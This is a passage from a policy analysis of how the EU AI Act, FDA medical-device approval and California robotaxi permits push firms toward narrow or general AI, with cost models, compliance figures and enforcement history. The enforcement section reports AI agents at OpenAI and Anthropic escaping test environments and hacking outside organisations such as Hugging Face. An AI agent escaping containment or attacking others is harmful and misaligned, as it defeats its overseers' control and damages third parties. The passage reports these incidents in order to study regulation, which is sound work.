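That last step is the closest the model rules come to a prohibition, and in principle it could keep a dangerous agent off the market permanently. But the company itself decides whether the risk is acceptable, although outside evaluators contribute to the assessment. Gardhouse and colleagues worry that so much discretion could weaken the constraint. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which The Future Society and other campaign groups object that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to be able to check claims about computing use and test results.

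### Why agents have no category of their own

The Act does not define "agent". *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith et al., 2026) says legislators left the term out deliberately because they wanted rules that would survive changes in how engineers build AI. An agent consists of a model and the software around it, including its tools, memory and permissions. The Act regulates the model under Chapter V, which contains Articles 53 and 55, and the finished product as an "AI system". The heaviest duties on AI systems are in Chapter III and apply only to high-risk systems.

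Suppose a laboratory in California supplies a model, a software company in Lyon builds a recruitment agent on it, and a retailer in Madrid uses the agent to rank applicants. The laboratory has the duties for general-purpose models. The software company has to manage the agent's risks, keep logs, make it accurate and allow for human oversight. The retailer has separate duties as a user. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that this division has a weakness, because the laboratory knows the model best but can't foresee every combination of tools, while the software company knows the tools but depends on the laboratory for information about the model.

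Recruitment is high-risk because it is on a list of eight sensitive areas, which also includes education and the administration of justice. Most of what agents do is not on the list. Nannini and colleagues compare common kinds of agent and find that agents that write, test and deploy code fall mainly under a transparency rule, with cybersecurity law added if the code ends up in certain products. Customer-service agents fall mainly under transparency and privacy rules, unless they help decide matters such as credit or insurance. Agents' earnings are most visible in programming, so the heaviest duties miss much of D, the extra profit from a general agent.

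A general agent could in theory do any of the high-risk jobs. Gardhouse and colleagues report that, under draft guidelines from May 2026, the Commission would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider clearly limited its purpose and excluded high-risk uses in the instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer would not be enough if those documents showed that such uses were feasible and foreseeable.

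This is the Act's most direct incentive to make a product narrower, but a seller can respond by changing the contract instead of the technology. It can bar customers from using the agent for hiring or exam marking and still sell it for everything else. A customer who ignores the terms and uses the agent for a high-risk purpose becomes the legal provider. The original seller normally has to help that customer comply, unless it clearly specified that nobody should adapt the system for high-risk use.

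The rules could be severe in high-risk areas. The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which presupposes a right answer. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of an agent allocating scarce housing assistance, where efficiency, fairness and local priorities conflict and no single decision is plainly correct. Nannini and colleagues go further, concluding that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in untraceable ways "cannot currently satisfy" the Act's requirements. If regulators agreed, they would in effect close those fields to many general agents while leaving them open to a narrow program with a fixed task. This may be the Act's strongest support for narrow AI, although it covers only certain fields and legislators have postponed the duties until December 2027 at the earliest.

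### The first four months of enforcement

*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) describes the four articles that give the Commission its powers over model providers. Article 91 lets it demand documents, Article 92 lets it evaluate a model, and Article 93 lets it order corrective measures. Article 101 lets it impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can fine a provider for refusing a request for information even if the provider's model complies with every rule.

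The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining the power to do so. The requests went to more than 30 providers, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). They covered security, the risks of advanced models, copyright and transparency. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, writes that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55.

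Over the summer, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and attacked other organisations. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic's Claude gained access to three organisations. Soares (2026) writes in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that OpenAI had failed to file a report the Act required about an earlier escape in May, when its models reached RubyGems, a service that distributes code. The reporting duty already applied in May, but the Commission could not yet fine companies for breaching it.

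On 11 September a Commission spokesman told companies to get their advanced models under control. He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary", according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that in October the AI Office sent both companies requests about the incidents after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. In November the Commission asked them for more information, including how many incidents had occurred and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor, Uuk reports.

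Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations and could open them in December or January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers. By then, the incidents had not led to any fine or market restriction.

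Any case will have to deal with the Act's exemption for research, because the agents escaped during internal tests and the Act is product law, designed around when something goes on sale. The Commission told Soares that the duties on advanced models cover the entire lifecycle, starting with the first large training run. But Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told her that there is no clear consensus on how the powers apply to unreleased models. If the exemption turns out to be wide, a firm could develop and test general agents in private with little exposure to the Act until it wanted to sell them.

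The other uncertainty is the chance of detection, p in the firm's test. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers began (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That is about one for each provider that received a request, and some of those providers release several models a year. The AI Office has tried to extend its reach with tools for complaints and whistleblowers, which Mätzler describes, and a channel for companies that build on others' models. An insider's report costs the regulator much less than an evaluation does. Still, Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the AI Office needs more resources, expertise and political backing.

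### What compliance costs

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the extra cost of complying for four sizes of model by adding up the costs of internal evaluation, external evaluation, and documentation and quality management. For the smallest model, it assumed five people would spend three months on internal evaluation at San Francisco salaries, which would cost €362,500. External evaluation would add about €101,000, and documentation and quality management €360,000.

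| Training compute | Investment in the model | Compliance cost | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | €61 million | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 FLOP | €234 million | €0.98 million | 0.42% |
| 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP (OpenAI's GPT-4) | €457 million | €1.03 million | 0.22% |
| 10^26 FLOP | €1,993 million | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

Investment rises about 33-fold from the first row to the last, while the compliance cost less than doubles. The cost is therefore smallest relative to investment for the largest models, which are the most likely to power general agents.

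These figures should be treated with caution because The Future Society priced a draft by the European Parliament, not the final law, and was campaigning for stricter rules, which a low estimate would support. It chose the most burdensome draft then under negotiation and budgeted generously for some items, such as a second external evaluation if a model failed the first. But it left out the cost of delay and could not have anticipated the Code of Practice. Protecting a leading model from foreign intelligence services might alone cost far more than the whole estimate.

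If the true cost were a hundred times higher, bringing a model at 10^26 FLOP into compliance would cost €141 million, about 7 percent of the investment in it. That could discourage a marginal project, but it would not persuade a company that expects tens of billions in profit from general agents to sell narrow products such as transcription software instead.

Once the Act's high-risk duties apply, a small firm with one narrow hiring product could face a higher cost relative to its size than the maker of the largest general model. The Future Society cites an earlier Commission estimate that a high-risk system would need a quality-management system costing about €330,000 and documentation costing another €20,000 to €30,000. For a hypothetical program that only ranks job applications and costs €2 million to develop, the total is about 18 percent of the investment. In that market, the Act may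 push customers and developers away from narrow AI.

### Why a larger fine would not keep firms narrow

A firm with a general model can comply, breach the rules and risk a fine, or give up the model and stay narrow. Complying costs K, breaching costs pF on average (where p is the chance of a fine and F is its size), and staying narrow costs D. If K is smaller than D, the firm will never choose to stay narrow, however large the fine. A larger fine only moves it from breach to compliance. Legislators wanted this because they designed the Act to make general models safer and more transparent, but it means the Act can't keep firms on narrow AI as long as compliance is possible and cheaper than staying narrow.

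The fines can also be small compared with the profits at stake. A hypothetical firm has $50 billion in worldwide turnover and $20 billion in profit, with a fifth of each from the EU. The maximum fine is 3 percent of turnover, or $1.5 billion. If a narrow business would have earned the firm $8 billion, then D, the profit it would give up by staying narrow, is $12 billion a year, eight times the maximum fine. With a 10 percent chance of receiving the maximum fine in any year, the expected fine is $150 million a year.

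The ceiling on fines also lags behind the revenue of a fast-growing company, because Article 101 bases it on turnover in the preceding financial year. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was nearly $4.6 billion, so a fine in 2026 could not exceed about $138 million.

At its late-October pace, the company was taking in about $222 million a day, so the largest possible fine equaled about 15 hours of sales. A fine in 2027 could be much larger because it would be based on 2026 revenue, and third-quarter revenue alone would raise the maximum by about $500 million.

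### Closing the European market

Losing the EU market would cost the hypothetical firm far more than a fine. The EU accounts for a fifth of its profit, or $4 billion a year, so a four-and-a-half-month withdrawal would cost as much as the maximum fine. The firm would pay a fine once, but it would keep losing this profit for as long as the order stood. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that market restriction is among the strongest tools in the Act.

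Even so, the firm would probably keep its agents. Let P be its worldwide profit with a general agent, N its profit as a narrow business, and s the EU's share of P. If the EU shuts the agent out, the firm still earns (1 − s)P elsewhere, so it turns narrow only when

N ≥ (1 − s)P

With P at $20 billion and s at one fifth, the right-hand side is $16 billion. The narrow business would earn only $8 billion, half of what is needed, so the firm would do better to leave Europe, or to sell narrow products there and agents everywhere else. This calculation may understate the loss from leaving Europe, since multinational customers might avoid a supplier that their European offices couldn't use. The result could also change if other countries followed the EU, but in this example, countries that together provide 60 percent of the firm's profit would have to close their markets.

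Withdrawal also depends on whether a particular model is dangerous, not on whether it is general. Pandit notes that a provider can announce that it has fixed the problem, or shut down the model and switched to another. The replacement can be just as general. To exclude general agents for long, the Commission would have to find that no available safeguard made them acceptable. It would then have to defend that finding in court and to European businesses that had lost tools their foreign competitors still used.

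A narrower order might be easier to sustain. Pandit suggests that regulators could restrict a model's access to the internet until its provider has dealt with the safety problems. The provider could keep selling a chatbot in Europe, and customers could still use it for most of what they do now, but an agent that can't reach websites, email or payment systems would lose much of its value. This would reduce D in Europe directly, at a lower cost to the European economy than a full withdrawal.

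## Locked algorithms in US medical device approval

In the United States, a company usually needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell software for diagnosing or treating disease. The permission covers a stated medical purpose and, by default, only the version of the software that the agency reviewed. This is a stronger lever than the EU's model rules, which let a compliant provider sell general models. A company that sells to hospitals and doctors can earn very little from an unauthorised device, so M in the firm's test, the profit lost from closed markets, may be most of its profit.

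### Intended use and the routes to market

Software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease (Bipartisan Policy Center, 2025). This definition covers a program that checks for irregular heartbeats but not one that books appointments. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) lists other exclusions, including software for patient records and software that encourages a healthy lifestyle. Congress also excluded some software that advises health professionals, provided they can check the basis for its recommendations themselves.

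AI devices reach the market by three main routes:

| Route | When it applies | What the maker has to show | AI devices so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Moderate risk, with a similar device already on sale | Substantial equivalence to the earlier device | 1,553 |
| De Novo | Low or moderate risk, with no similar device | Safety and effectiveness of a new type of device | 40 |
| Premarket approval | High risk | Safety and effectiveness, with clinical evidence | 21 |

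The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices contained 1,614 devices when last updated on 4 September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). About 96 percent of the devices came through 510(k), according to Mesko's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. Under this route, the maker compares its product with an earlier one, called the predicate, in purpose, technology and performance.

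All three routes tie the evidence to the intended use, which favours narrow products. If testing a program for one condition cost $1 million, for example, a firm with a detector for collapsed lungs would pay that once and could cite an earlier detector as its predicate. A firm with a general diagnostic agent for 60 conditions would pay $60 million and have no predicate. It could seek clearance for one condition at a time, but in the meantime it could sell only what a specialist could have sold. The system therefore delays general products more than it forbids them.

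The system also favours locked algorithms, which give the same output for the same input and do not change through use. An adaptive algorithm keeps learning from new patients, so by June it may behave differently from the version the FDA tested in January. According to the Congressional Research Service, the agency evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. The FDA had not approved any continuously learning device as of November 2024, according to the Norwegian Directorate of Health. A language model can fail the definition of a locked algorithm even if it never learns from its users, because it may give different answers to the same question.

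The FDA enforces this. In 2026 it sent a warning letter about unauthorised software changes to a patient monitor, according to Arnold & Porter's *Virtual & Digital Health Digest* (2026).

It is harder to say how much of the industry's narrowness is due to the law. Radiology accounts for 1,230 of the 1,614 devices, and AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* describes a study that found few devices in many specialties that treat large numbers of patients. Developers would probably have built narrow AI for medical images anyway, since hospitals hold millions of them and a program's errors are easy to count. By Mesko's count, the FDA authorised 6 AI devices in 2015 and 335 in 2025, which suggests that a narrow industry can grow under strict approval.

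### Changing a device without a new application

If a hospital buys a new scanner, retraining a locked algorithm could make it more accurate, but a significant change may require a new application to the FDA. In April 2019 the FDA published a discussion paper that introduced the predetermined change control plan, in which the maker describes, as part of its application, the changes it expects to make and how it will test each one. If the FDA authorises the plan together with the device, the maker can make those changes without applying again.

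Citeline's *A Brave New World* reports that about 130 companies and other interested parties responded to the paper, and that many wanted lighter regulation of software updates. The first plans appeared in 2020, before Congress authorised them in 2022, according to the law firm Covington's alert *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Final guidance for AI devices followed in December 2024, and the Congressional Research Service cites a version from August 2025.

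One such plan belongs to UpDoc, an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. The FDA (2025) cleared the app and the plan together on 23 December 2025. The plan allows five kinds of change:

- new default settings and definitions, such as how many glucose readings go into an average;
- more types of insulin;
- more dosing options, such as counting the carbohydrates in a meal;
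- changes to the interface, such as adding Spanish or Mandarin;
- new ways to enter the same data.

(In its *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, the FDA refers to six kinds but lists only these five.)

If UpDoc wanted to import glucose readings from Apple's HealthKit instead of having patients enter them, it would first confirm that the list covers the change, which it does as a new way to enter the same data. The company would then run automated tests on the new code and the rest of the software, and every test would have to pass. Clinical experts would review the change, and engineers would check that it was compatible. Imported readings would have to match manual entries exactly, with no unit conversion errors. A blood glucose level of 7 millimoles per litre is the same as 126 milligrams per decilitre, so software that confused the two units could badly misjudge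 a dose. UpDoc would then document the change, tell its users and release the update.

The plan would not cover letting a language model choose the dose, because every change has to preserve "deterministic insulin dosing logic" and leave the core clinical decisions unchanged. UpDoc would have to assess whether such a change needed a new application. In the clearance letter, the FDA warned that failing to file a required application would make the device adulterated and misbranded, in violation of federal law.

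The plan therefore allows some changes to an otherwise locked algorithm. UpDoc can make the substantive change of raising the maximum dose that a clinician may set, but it can't change the calculator so that it makes its own medical judgements.

### What the FDA cleared in UpDoc

UpDoc (2026) announced the clearance on 25 June, six months after receiving it, and described the app as the first medical software with "patient-facing large language models". According to Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, the language model handles the conversation and a locked algorithm calculates the dose.

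The clearance documents confirm the part about the dose. A clinician chooses the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood glucose target and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient enters readings by keypad, chat or voice, and cloud software calculates the next dose. UpDoc, which wrote the 510(k) summary, states there that the instructions depend "solely" on the clinician's protocol.

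For instance, a clinician might tell the app to add 2 units whenever the average fasting glucose is above 130 milligrams per decilitre. A patient who takes 20 units and averages 150 will then get 22 units, however the conversation goes. By default, no adjustment can exceed 20 percent, which is 4 units for this patient. If the patient mentions a symptom that the protocol doesn't cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

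Neither the 510(k) summary nor the FDA's decision summary mentions a language model. They refer to a "Conversation Service" and to voice and chat interfaces, which a company could build with older technology. The evidence for a language model comes from UpDoc's announcement and a patent examined in Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed*. The patent describes a language model that gathers information from the patient, and in its examples a clinical algorithm sets the dose. This fits the company's account, but the product may differ from what the patent describes.

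The language model can still affect the dose. If the app transcribed "one fifteen" as "one fifty", the patient's average could rise above 130, and the algorithm would correctly apply its rule to the wrong number. The cap on adjustments limits the damage from such a mistake. UpDoc tested the software, its security and its usability, but did no clinical testing. The FDA accepted the comparison with d-Nav, an older insulin calculator with a keypad, and cleared the app 85 days after receiving the application. Both products fall under a regulation for calculators that predict lung function, which shows how broadly the agency can interpret an existing category when a product's purpose is familiar.

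### Why officials still counted no generative devices

On 10 June 2026 the Congressional Research Service wrote that the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device with generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. UpDoc announced its language model fifteen days later, so the researchers are unlikely to have known about it. But a government spokesperson gave MedTech Dive the same account of FDA authorisations after the announcement, so timing can't fully explain the discrepancy.

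A more likely explanation is that the FDA classifies devices by what they do. In its later discussion paper, the agency wrote that it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices" (quoted in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, 2026). On that view, it cleared an insulin calculator that patients can talk to, and the calculation is not generative. The FDA also compiles its list of AI devices from public information, and UpDoc's public documents do not mention a language model. The company's claim and the official count can therefore both be right, although this is an inference and the agency may have other reasons. According to AuntMinnie's *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update*, the FDA has said it will explore ways to tag devices that contain foundation models, which would make the count easier to interpret.

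UpDoc is only a partial success for a narrow-AI equilibrium. Approval has kept the riskiest decision in a narrow, predictable program. But if UpDoc rents its language model from a developer of general models, that developer gets paid even though the model never chooses a dose. The FDA restricts what a company may claim and sell as a medical device, and a device with a very narrow claim can still contain a general model.

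### The 2026 discussion paper

Several companies want to go further than UpDoc. The FDA has granted breakthrough designation to tools that draft radiology reports and to a patient-facing application from RecovryAI. This status speeds up review but does not permit sales. On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper for comment, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which does not change any rules.

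In the paper, the FDA proposes to judge risk on two axes. The first is how independently the software acts. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists four levels of independence: giving information without directing anyone, directing an action, acting under a professional's supervision, and acting with full autonomy. The second axis is the consequence of relying on a wrong answer, which ranges from limited to severe.

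Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain FDA clearance, reports some of the agency's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy ranks low on the scale, while telling someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department ranks high, even though the software only gives advice. Among autonomous actions, prescribing an antibiotic for a confirmed throat infection carries less risk than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. A maker can't lower its score by adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction.

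The first axis is a scale of autonomy. If the FDA required more evidence at each step up the scale, the extra cost of compliance (K) would rise with a product's autonomy, giving firms a reason to keep a clinician in charge. But Covington notes that the agency hasn't said how much evidence it would want in each part of the grid. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes but warns against sharp lines between categories, because manufacturers might design products around the lines instead of reducing the risk.

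### Testing a device like a doctor

The paper's approach to evidence could help general systems. Nobody can test a chatbot on every question a patient might ask, so the FDA suggests assessing its competence, much as medical schools examine doctors without covering every possible case. The device would undergo standard tests of clinical knowledge, safe behaviour and reliability, among other things. An agent would also have to show that it can plan several steps, notice when a tool fails and consult a person before doing anything irreversible.

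The maker would then confirm the results under more realistic conditions. It might run the device on old patient records, or use "shadow deployment", in which the device works alongside clinicians but nobody acts on its output. Riskier devices might need a study with patients.

In the earlier example, separate evidence for 60 conditions cost $60 million. If one broad examination covered all of them for $15 million, it would be cheaper for any product with more than 15 uses, and the general agent's disadvantage would shrink by $45 million. The actual saving would probably be smaller, because the FDA would still choose tests to fit the device's intended use. The Chamber objects to "generalized competency" and wants tests tied to specific tasks. Its proposal would preserve more of the present system's bias toward narrow products, although the Chamber was not trying to keep AI narrow and some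 of its members build foundation models.

### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring after it

The paper's most consequential question may be whether to accept "greater premarket uncertainty" in return for closer monitoring after a device goes on sale. The monitoring could include repeating the original tests, having clinicians review samples of real conversations and watching for declining performance.

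Innolitics defends the exchange by arguing that a study before sale tests only one version of the software in one group of patients, and can bankrupt a small company before it earns anything. The consultancy would profit from a larger market for such devices, but its point about what studies can detect is sound. If a device has a fault that harms one patient in 5,000, there is about an 82 percent chance that a trial of 1,000 patients will include no cases ((1 − 1/5,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.82). Once 100,000 people use the device, the fault will harm about 20 of them, and good monitoring may reveal the pattern.

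However, monitoring finds the fault only after it has hurt people. For common faults, a trial is much safer. If the device harmed one patient in 100, a trial of 1,000 patients would almost certainly reveal the problem, whereas releasing the device to 100,000 people could injure up to 1,000 of them.

Monitoring also has to be done properly. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that monitoring standards are already looser than they should be. Kayla Cristales, a lawyer who follows the FDA, expects the agency to rely heavily on companies to report on their own products. When the FDA asked about monitoring AI devices in 2025, the manufacturers' association AdvaMed opposed "duplicative or prescriptive new requirements", according to an earlier report from MedTech Dive. If the agency required less evidence before sale and the industry then succeeded in weakening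 the monitoring, the overall burden on firms would fall.

Lenz doubts the FDA will go that far. Its guidance already allows data collected after sale to fill some gaps, but in her firm's experience the agency has been reluctant to accept this. She also thinks the monitoring proposals may need new legal powers, a question the paper leaves open.

### A lock that someone else can open

Many generative devices will run on a model that another company trains and updates. If that company replaced the model after a device was tested and cleared, the device would behave differently even though its maker had changed nothing.

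Covington describes several remedies that the FDA is considering, including contracts that oblige suppliers to announce updates and technical controls that detect them. Suppliers could also file confidential information about a model with the agency for device makers to cite in their applications. Filing would be voluntary, and the FDA acknowledges that suppliers have "limited incentive to disclose". A device maker could instead insist on one fixed version of the model. That would keep the algorithm locked, but the supplier would have to keep running an old model for what might be a small customer.

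The FDA received more than 500 comments on the paper, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Groups representing hospitals and doctors want developers to be held accountable for the safety of generative devices (Vaidya 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). Their position also bears on who is liable when a device causes harm. Others wanted certainty more than any particular rule. Sharif Vakili, the head of UpDoc, told MedTech Dive that without FDA leadership, companies would face a patchwork of regulations or bad actors and the reaction to them.

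Binding rules could take years. After the 2019 paper, the FDA published an action plan in 2021 and its main guidance only later. Covington observes that policy developed in the meantime through individual decisions. The first generative devices cleared may therefore influence the standard more than the paper itself.

### The TEMPO pilot

The FDA is already running a small pilot, TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes), that exchanges early access for data. Firms can offer digital devices without the usual premarket authorisation while they collect data on how patients fare. The FDA (2026) announced the glucose-sensor company Dexcom as the first participant on 22 July and plans to select up to about ten firms in each of four clinical areas. The devices are for patients in a Medicare programme that pays for measurable improvements in health instead of for each service.

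Another participant, Limbic, uses an AI voice agent to provide cognitive behavioural therapy by phone, although some states ban AI therapy. Limbic's agent is more autonomous than UpDoc's calculator because the conversation is the treatment, with no locked algorithm between the AI and the patient.

In the firm's test, TEMPO reduces M because a participant can reach patients without first getting clearance. The pilot has room for about forty firms, so it barely changes the market as a whole, and the FDA continues to evaluate the devices while it runs. The results could have a larger effect. If patients do well, companies outside the pilot will have a strong argument for the same treatment. If patients do badly, the case for requiring evidence before sale will be stronger.

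### Health advice outside device law

A patient who wants to know how much insulin to take can also ask a general chatbot. UpDoc needed FDA clearance to answer that question, and its users need a prescription and a clinician's plan. The chatbot can answer without any of these, as long as its maker presents it as a general assistant and not as a diabetes treatment. MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots are currently outside the FDA's purview.

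At an FDA advisory meeting in 2025, the AI ethics researcher William Agnew cited a study in *JMIR Mental Health* in which nearly a quarter of people who use large language models reported using one for mental health. The share who ask about health of any kind must be at least as large, since this figure leaves out people who ask only about physical illness. Agnew also told the meeting that some chatbots falsely claim to be therapists.

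The FDA has not announced a plan to regulate general chatbots under device law. When MedTech Dive asked whether it was working on a policy for generative AI in mental health, the government's spokesperson did not answer directly. The agency plans guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental health devices, but that would help only with products that already count as devices. Covington notes that the August paper doesn't settle which generative functions are devices.

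Recent policy has moved the boundary in the other direction. In January 2026 the FDA replaced its guidance on wellness products and on software that supports clinical decisions. Nixon Peabody's *For 2026, FDA signals shifts in digital health framework* (2026) calls the change "a marked shift", and the Congressional Research Service describes the new approach as somewhat deregulatory. Companies were already offering products that fell outside the rules. In 2024 Dexcom gave its over-the-counter glucose sensors a generative feature that makes personal wellness recommendations, and said that it needed no FDA submission. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who advises such firms, told MedTech Dive that most generative tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", for example by handling administrative work.

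For advice that patients seek on their own, device law therefore puts narrow AI at a disadvantage. The maker of a specialised product bears the cost of clearance and the maker of a general one doesn't, so K is negative. Stricter approval would widen the difference. A start-up with a good program for one illness might conclude that it can't compete with a chatbot that its customers already have and that can answer the same question without having to be proven accurate.

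### Where approval could work elsewhere

Hospitals are different because doctors and insurers stand between the product and the patient. A hospital has legal and professional reasons to refuse an unauthorised device. State laws on who may practise medicine also keep clinicians in charge of diagnosis and treatment, as McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* explains. Approval is effective here because the buyers help enforce it, which raises p, the chance of detection, without the FDA having to inspect every sale.

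Other fields with similar gatekeepers could copy this system. Aviation authorities already decide which equipment an airline may fly, so they could require locked software for a stated function and a change plan for updates. Programming has no such gatekeepers, so a company can buy a general agent and use it the same day without approval from a licensed professional or an insurer. Approval is therefore hardest to impose in programming, where a narrow-AI equilibrium would need it most.

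A government could try to close the gap by regulating chatbots according to how people use them. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wants greater oversight of chatbots and AI companions whether or not their makers market them for health. A developer would then need evidence for a very wide range of medical questions, or would have to make its chatbot refuse them. Refusal would protect the market for specialised medical products, but the developer would lose only its health users, and the chatbot would remain a general agent for everything else.

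## Permits and limits on what AI may do without a human

A law can also limit how much a system may do before a person has to step in. The same model can draft an email for someone to check or send one without review, and such a limit affects only the second use. Customers pay for agents largely to avoid doing or checking the work themselves, so a strict limit could remove much of D, the extra profit from a general agent.

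California has used permits to limit the autonomy of cars since 2014. The cars are narrow AI, but the permits show how such a limit can change as the technology improves.

### The three stages of a California permit

The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) explains how two state agencies share the job. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether driverless cars may use public roads, and the Commission decides whether their operator may charge passengers. The DMV adopted new rules in 2026, set out in California DMV's *Order to Adopt* and a companion order on testing. A company that wants to run ordinary-sized cars without drivers goes through three stages:

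| Stage | Person in the driver's seat | Main evidence required | Fares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | Yes | Tests under controlled conditions, a safety case, $5 million of insurance or similar cover | No |
| Testing without a driver | No | 50,000 test miles with a driver, a safety case, a constant link to remote staff | No |
| Commercial deployment | No | 50,000 test miles without a driver, a safety case, records of collisions, hard braking and stranded cars | Yes, if the Commission agrees |

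A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that the car is safe enough for its intended use. The DMV requires heavy trucks to complete 500,000 miles at each phase, according to Automotive Fleet's *California Adopts Sweeping New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*.

Each permit applies to an operational design domain, the roads and conditions the company designed the car for. The company has to certify that the car can't drive itself anywhere else. To add a new area, it files an amended application, normally with another 25,000 test miles, and updates its passenger safety plan for the Commission. Approval can be slow. The DMV approved the latest expansion by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, in November 2025, and the Commission approved it almost nine months later.

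The required test miles cost little compared with the technology. At an average of 20 miles an hour, 50,000 miles take 2,500 hours, so a test driver who costs $50 an hour would add $125,000. Waymo drove more than 13 million test miles and secured seven approvals between 2014 and 2023, according to The Star's *Musk touts California robotaxis but Tesla does nothing to get permits* (2026). Its mileage was more than 260 times the present minimum for one stage. Waymo's main expense was evidently making a car that could pass, which it would have needed anyway to avoid crashes.

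### How Cruise lost its permits

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a vehicle hit a pedestrian, who fell into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi braked hard and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the pedestrian still underneath, and travelled about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour. In its suspension order, California DMV (2023) writes that the video Cruise showed officials the next day ended at the first stop. The DMV learned about the second movement from another agency and received the full video on 13 October.

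On 24 October, the DMV immediately suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists grounds including that the cars were unsafe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The suspension had no fixed end, and Cruise had to satisfy the DMV before it could return. Cruise could still test with a safety driver, so it was in effect back at the first stage.

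Less than eleven weeks earlier, the Commission had allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco. The city had asked the Commission to set safety requirements first and expand the service in steps, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney applauds DMV decision* (2023).

The suspension mattered far more to Cruise than any fine. The Commission later fined it $112,500 for withholding information, a trivial sum for General Motors. Losing the permits stopped its driverless business in the state. General Motors ended its funding of the robotaxi service in December 2024, citing the cost of expansion and growing competition. In the firm's test, M (the profit lost from a closed market) far outweighed pF (the expected fine).

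The case also exposed a weakness in detection, because the DMV relied on Cruise to report what its car had done. Without the other agency, the DMV might have learned the truth later or never. The 2026 rules require more data from companies and add milder sanctions, allowing the DMV to order a company to run fewer cars, serve a smaller area, operate for shorter hours or put a person back in the vehicle. A regulator may be more willing to use such measures than to close a whole service.

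### How far driverless services have grown

Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, about 51,000 a day and 50 percent more than a year earlier (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). But it gave 3 percent fewer rides in the third quarter than in the second, and nearly half of the miles it drove in the third quarter had no passenger aboard.

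Waymo's driverless service reached 14 cities in September, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). The company has about 4,000 cars and reportedly wants 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026).

Remote staff still help Waymo's cars, but rarely. By Hubbard's figures, they assisted during 161,824 stops in the third quarter, or about once every 206 miles. A safety driver would have had to watch every mile, so much of a driverless permit's value to a company is the human attention it saves.

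### A limit or a route?

The permits hold back companies that haven't qualified. The Star reported in February 2026 that Tesla had logged only 562 test miles with California since 2016, and none since 2019. At the time, Tesla held only the entry-level permit, which requires a person in the driver's seat. Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo* adds that Tesla carries passengers in the state under the kind of licence limousine companies use. Its rivals Zoox and Nuro had driverless testing permits, but Zoox's rides in San Francisco were free.

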